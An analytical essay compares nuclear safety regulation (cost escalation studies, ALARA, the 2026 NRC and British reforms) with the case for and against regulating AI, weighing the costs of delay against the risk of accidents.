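Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst critical of nuclear power, studied 46 American reactors completed between 1971 and 1978. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), he found that their cost per unit of capacity rose 142 per cent after inflation, compared with 68 per cent for coal plants. He attributed most of the rise to new safety requirements, which regulators added to keep the total risk from growing with the number of reactors. The physicist Bernard Cohen, who supported nuclear power, also blamed safety rules, but thought them excessive. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), he estimated that the rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, partly because builders had to redo finished work when requirements changed.

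Some of those late changes had good reasons. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, checking for air leaks with a candle, set fire to the material around some electrical cables. The fire disabled safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. The NRC later required plants, including those already running, to protect or separate such cables.

More recent work attributes less of the cost increase to safety rules. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Trancik and colleagues, 2020) breaks American plants down into their components and traces why each became more expensive. Indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision made up more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. Changes in technical requirements, including safety rules, explained roughly a third, and some of those changes also served other purposes. If a plant's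 cost tripled from $2 billion to $6 billion and safety rules caused a third of the rise, the plant would still have cost about $4.7 billion without them.

The division is not exact, because a new safety rule can also create more work for engineers and supervisors. It can delay construction, which adds interest. At 7 per cent interest, a plant with $6 billion of construction work costs about $7.1 billion if the builder spreads the spending evenly over five years, and about $8.6 billion over ten.

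Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and found that costs rose much less in several of them than in the United States, and fell in South Korea. Critics objected that leaving out interest hid the cost of delay, and that the Korean figures came from the industry. But if those figures are even roughly right, a country can regulate reactors without making each one more expensive than the last. Korean companies built the same few designs repeatedly, so they ran into fewer unexpected problems.

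The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia are also evidence that regulation is not the only cause of delays and high costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had approved their design before the main construction began, but they entered service about seven years late and cost around $35 billion in total instead of the expected $14 billion. The builders had started before the detailed plans were complete, and the main contractor went bankrupt.

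### Lives saved by reactors and lost when they close

Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels, mostly coal, would otherwise have generated the electricity, and multiplied the amount from each fuel by its published death rate. Those rates could be wrong by a factor of about four in either direction. Benjamin Sovacool and other critics replied that, without reactors, countries might have used less energy or built more renewable power.

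Studies of nuclear plant closures need fewer assumptions about history. After Fukushima, Germany shut about half of its nuclear capacity. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records and a machine-learning model to estimate how German power plants would have run without the closures. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the resulting air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the total cost to society was $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 put the annual cost at €3 billion to €8 billion, still mostly from pollution deaths.

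After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut all its reactors, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) compared prices, temperatures and deaths in 21 large cities with 28 per cent of the population. They estimated that the higher prices caused 1,280 additional deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014 because people used less heating. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident, though more than 2,000 people died from the strain of evacuation. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that people also died because they used less air conditioning in hot weather when the government asked them to save power.

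These figures are good evidence that closing a working reactor can kill people. They are weaker evidence against licensing or inspection, because Germany's closures were a political decision about plants that its regulators considered safe enough to run. Japan's case is more mixed, since its plants needed better protection against earthquakes and tsunamis. An analyst who blamed ordinary regulation for such deaths would have to know how many more reactors companies would have built under lighter rules, and how many more accidents would have happened.

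### As low as reasonably achievable

Nuclear operators in the United States must keep radiation doses below fixed limits, and then reduce them further to a level "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The requirement to reduce doses further is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is free of risk. Under this model, every reduction in dose has some benefit, however small.

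On paper, the word "reasonably" limits how much an operator must spend to reduce doses. The NRC values avoided radiation at about $5,200 per person-rem, which is a dose of one rem to one person or a hundredth of a rem to each of 100 people. Extra shielding that spared 100 workers a hundredth of a rem each per year would therefore be worth up to about $5,200 a year, and an operator could reasonably refuse to spend $50,000 a year on it.

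Critics say the principle works differently in practice. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), the NRC now argues that people have interpreted ALARA as requiring lower doses "without a reasonable stopping point", so that operators are expected to use any available method, however little it helps. Devanney, the engineer who wants competing inspection firms, makes the more basic objection that if "reasonable" means whatever the industry can afford, any saving elsewhere in a plant makes another precaution affordable, and nuclear power can never become cheap. This is a strong objection to judging precautions by ability to pay, but a fixed price for each unit of dose avoids it.

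In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove ALARA from its rules and have operators take set precautions as doses reached particular levels. The main dose limits would stay at 100 millirem (0.1 rem) a year for the public and 5 rem for workers, though some workers could receive up to twice the annual limit if their five-year average stayed below it. The NRC would also raise its level for radioactive releases from 10 to 25 millirem a year. It estimates that 70 years at the higher level would raise a person's excess risk of fatal cancer from about 4 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports the agency's response that real doses would be far lower, because the calculation assumes a person living at the edge of the site.

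Research on low-dose radiation gives the NRC little support for dropping ALARA. Nuclear News reports that two large studies of radiation workers have so far supported a roughly linear relation between dose and risk for some cancers, even at low doses, and that the NRC found no alternative model ready for regulators to use. When the NRC denied petitions to abandon ALARA some years earlier, it said that the principle does not require the lowest possible dose. It still holds that view, but now says that unclear wording and uneven enforcement justify dropping the principle.

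The enforcement of ALARA does need fixing. Kathryn Higley, who heads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, told McDermott that a worker wearing full protective gear in a contaminated area may suffer heat stress that does more harm than the small radiation dose the gear prevents. But Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists would improve ALARA rather than abolish it, since it already allows such trade-offs. Katy Huff, a former head of nuclear energy at the Energy Department, had likewise expected the NRC to clarify what "reasonable" means.

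The savings also look small. The NRC estimates that its proposal would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, or about 0.03 per cent of the cost of the new Vogtle reactors. The estimate might leave out some savings for designers of new reactors, who could plan for clearer rules from the start. Even so, judging by the NRC's figures, ALARA is probably a minor reason why reactors are expensive.

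### The reforms in America and Britain

The proposal on ALARA is one result of Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The order called for American nuclear capacity to grow from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050, required the NRC to rewrite its regulations, and set an 18-month limit for deciding on a new reactor of any type. The table lists the main changes that followed.

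| Date in 2026 | Change | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| July | Remove ALARA | Proposed |
| July | Rewrite reactor licensing in a 553-page rule | Proposed |
| July | Rewrite environmental reviews | Proposed |
| October | Let applicants use results from the Energy and War Departments' demonstration reactors | Final |
| October | Finish most contested hearings in about a year, and the simplest in six months | Final |
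| November | Limit the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards mainly to new or important safety questions | Direct final rule |

Some of these changes save time without lowering the standard. Hearings used to wait until the NRC's staff had finished their technical review, but the two will now run at the same time, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026). Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants may use test results from a government demonstration reactor but must identify any differences in design or site that could affect safety.

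Narrowing the Advisory Committee's role differs from other savings because it removes a second opinion. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change "focuses that expertise where it matters most", in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The narrower role is sensible for a tenth copy of a familiar design, but somebody has to decide in advance which questions are new or important. Regulators can misjudge this, as they did before Three Mile Island, when they had concentrated on a different kind of leak from the one that occurred.

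The industry had asked for much of this. *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), by the American trade association the Nuclear Energy Institute, recommended parallel hearings, a narrower Advisory Committee and quick approval of designs that the government had already tested. It also proposed that companies run the mock attacks on their own plants, and that some lower-risk reactors have fewer resident inspectors or none. Those two changes would weaken the regulator's ability to check what a company tells it, and would probably save little compared with the cost of building a plant.

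A British government taskforce under the economist John Fingleton reported in November 2025 that nuclear regulation had become too complicated and too cautious. The government accepted all 47 of its recommendations, which included a single commission to coordinate regulators and a clearer definition of tolerable risk. The taskforce's best-known example was the £700 million cost of protecting fish at the Hinkley Point C plant, including an underwater sound system that it calculated would save one salmon about every 12 years. Conservation groups disputed the figures. The example concerns wildlife rather than reactor safety, so part of the cost that people blame on nuclear safety rules comes from other laws.

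Wangmo reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations by September 2026. Some promised clarifications, including one on how to define risk, were more than 90 days late.

### Electricity for AI

AI companies are now among the most eager customers for new reactors. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that the companies' demand for electricity and talk of an AI arms race are serving as an excuse to weaken nuclear safety. They defend the linear no-threshold model by arguing that international scientific bodies have repeatedly examined the alternatives and found too little human evidence for them at low doses. They also argue that critics misread ALARA as a duty to minimise doses, when it already weighs cost and feasibility, and that if inspectors apply it badly, the solution is to correct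 how they apply it.

Guerra and Khlaaf make a more original argument about fairness. The public accepted the risks of nuclear power partly because it got low-carbon electricity in return. If a reactor supplies only a data centre, its neighbours bear the risk while the AI company gets the power. Guerra and Khlaaf also object to companies using language models to draft licence applications, because writing a safety case is meant to make the people responsible for a plant understand its dangers. They warn that an accident after such changes could permanently damage public trust in nuclear energy.

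The NRC's proposal supports part of this, because it lists global competition in AI among the reasons for urgent action. But AI cannot be the whole explanation, since the Nuclear Energy Institute says it has asked for major reform for more than a decade, and Congress passed a law to speed up licensing in 2024, before Trump's order. Guerra and Khlaaf's case against hurrying is stronger. They report that AI companies want between 5 and 50 additional gigawatts by 2028, while a large reactor produces about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop, so faster licensing would do little to meet that deadline. Their claim about fairness depends on how much the public benefits from AI, and they consider those benefits largely unproven.

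### What a year's delay in AI would cost

Some of those gains are now measurable. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and choosing tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent, while the physicians, who could consult reference materials, correctly diagnosed 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

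David Newman-Toker and colleagues (2023) estimated that diagnostic errors contribute to about 371,000 deaths a year in the United States, though other researchers think such estimates are too high. If better diagnosis with AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would save about 37,000 people a year, and a rule that delayed it by a year would lead to about 37,000 more deaths. This holds even if hospitals adopted the system slowly, because the delay would push back every stage of adoption. The total loss would eventually equal a year of benefits at the level reached once adoption had levelled off, rather than the smaller benefits of the first year.

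Judged by deaths alone, a delay is worth accepting if r × D is greater than T × B, where r is how much the delay reduces the probability of a disaster, D is the number of deaths the disaster would cause, T is the delay in years, and B is the number of lives the technology would save each year. The table gives the smallest r that would justify a delay when B is 37,000.

| Deaths in the disaster | One-year delay | Two-week delay |
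|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 37 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| 1 million | 3.7 | 0.14 |
| 10 million | 0.37 | 0.014 |
| 800 million | 0.005 | 0.0002 |

The last row shows the deaths of about a tenth of humanity, the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. To support a year's delay, someone who takes that danger seriously needs to believe only that the delay would help very slightly. Someone who expects at most 100,000 deaths should reject a year's delay but might accept two weeks of testing, if the tests were good.

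Three of the four inputs are largely unknown. B could be far too low, because it counts one use of AI in one country, or far too high, because it should count only benefits that depend on the delayed models. Microsoft's system already exists, and a rule on training new frontier models would not stop a hospital from using it. Estimates of D range from a few dozen deaths to the death of everyone alive.

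The reduction in probability, r, is the hardest to estimate. A delay improves safety only if somebody uses the time to test models or improve safeguards. It could increase the danger if a less careful developer took the lead, and the military value of AI makes it more likely that one would try to. Regulators can learn more about r, for example by requiring a fixed period of outside tests before release and recording how often the tests find something serious.

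### How drug regulators make the same choice

Drug regulators have to weigh the risk of approving a drug that harms people against the risk of holding back one that would save lives. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of safety, and most American families escaped a drug that injured more than 10,000 babies elsewhere. Patients who die while waiting for a good drug are harder to identify, so regulators rarely get the blame for their deaths.

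After thalidomide, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the law, and concluded that patients lost more from the law than they gained. Critics answered that the fall had begun before the law and that some of the missing drugs would have been useless.

Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how strict the FDA should be for different diseases. The usual standard allows a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that does not work. They found that the best threshold was 23.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, and 1.2 per cent for prostate cancer. Their calculation relied on knowing how many patients each disease kills and how often a trial of a given size gives the wrong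 answer. An AI regulator has no comparable figures, but it could follow the same principle by demanding less evidence for a diagnostic tool that doctors supervise than for agents with access to the open internet.

The FDA also reduced delay without accepting weaker evidence. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. A delay caused by a queue leads to as many deaths as an equally long delay for careful tests, without reducing risk. For AI, this suggests that a testing institute should have enough staff and computers to start on a model the day it is ready.

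### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should mostly avoid restricting AI development. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. After a method is invented, companies have to build products with it, and hospitals, banks and factories have to change how they work, which usually takes decades. If AI follows that pattern, society will have time to notice problems and correct them.

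They also reject calculations like the one above, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. A government that restricts people based on such an estimate, they argue, is acting on little more than opinion. They recommend policies that would help whether or not the pessimists are right, by building resilience, which is society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Such policies include better protection for computer networks and public health, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and regulators in every sector who understand AI.

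Restriction fails their test because it could make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Licences and limits on open models would leave a few companies in control, and millions of users would be exposed to the flaws of the same few models. France had a similar problem in 2022, when its state utility had to shut about a dozen of the country's 56 reactors after finding cracks in similar pipes, because so many of them used the same designs. Restrictions would also keep useful tools from defenders, who need them to find weaknesses before attackers do. And they would have to work everywhere, since one leak or one foreign developer could defeat them.

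Finally, they argue that a model is often the wrong place for a safeguard. A model asked to write a polite email to a company's customers cannot distinguish a marketing department from a fraudster. An email provider can see where the message came from and how many people received it. Safeguards there work whichever model wrote the message, even one that no regulator controls.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a convincing case against relying on restriction alone, and much of what they recommend overlaps with the reporting systems of high-hazard industries. Their case is less convincing for laboratory research. Slow adoption offered no protection against the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not yet released the models involved. Resilience did help, because Hugging Face detected the intruder. But society can recover from harm only if enough of it is still working, and an engineered pandemic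 might kill millions before anyone could adapt. Requiring isolated computers and outside tests would do little harm if AI proves to be a normal technology, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's own standard such rules are easier to defend than a ban on open models.

### When an accident costs more than the rules

People who want AI to advance quickly may have reason to accept regulation, because one major accident could delay progress more than the rules would.

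Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the year after the Chernobyl accident, and the country closed its last reactors by 1990, although none was of the Chernobyl type. Zsuzsanna Csereklyei (2014) found that the accident reduced the number of new reactors worldwide, and that in some regions the effect lasted 20 to 25 years. Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang (2024) estimated that 318 million years of life were lost to pollution from the fossil fuels used instead. Their estimate depends on the assumption that countries would otherwise have kept building reactors at something like the earlier pace, which is doubtful given the rising cost of reactors. Even a tenth of that loss would be far more than the harm from the accident's radiation.

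The evidence from Three Mile Island is weaker. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. Csereklyei found that the accident had no worldwide effect on new construction. But it did bring stricter rules and long delays for plants already under construction.

A safety rule can speed up a technology on balance by preventing accidents that would delay it more than the rule does. If there is a 20 per cent chance of an accident that would set AI back ten years, a rule that halves the chance saves an average of one year (0.1 × 10). Anyone who cares only about progress should accept the rule if it delays AI by less than a year. Nobody knows the true numbers, and the argument does not support a rule that does little to prevent accidents.

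AI might also suffer less from an accident than nuclear power did. Coal and gas could replace reactors, but aviation has no good substitute on long routes. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators grounded that model, for about 20 months in the United States, while people kept flying in other aircraft. More than a billion people now use AI, so even an accident much worse than the Hugging Face break-in would probably lead to bans on particular models or uses before it stopped the whole field. But frightened governments may not choose those bans carefully, as the Italian vote suggests, and a hospital could lose a useful diagnostic tool because of an accident at an unrelated company.
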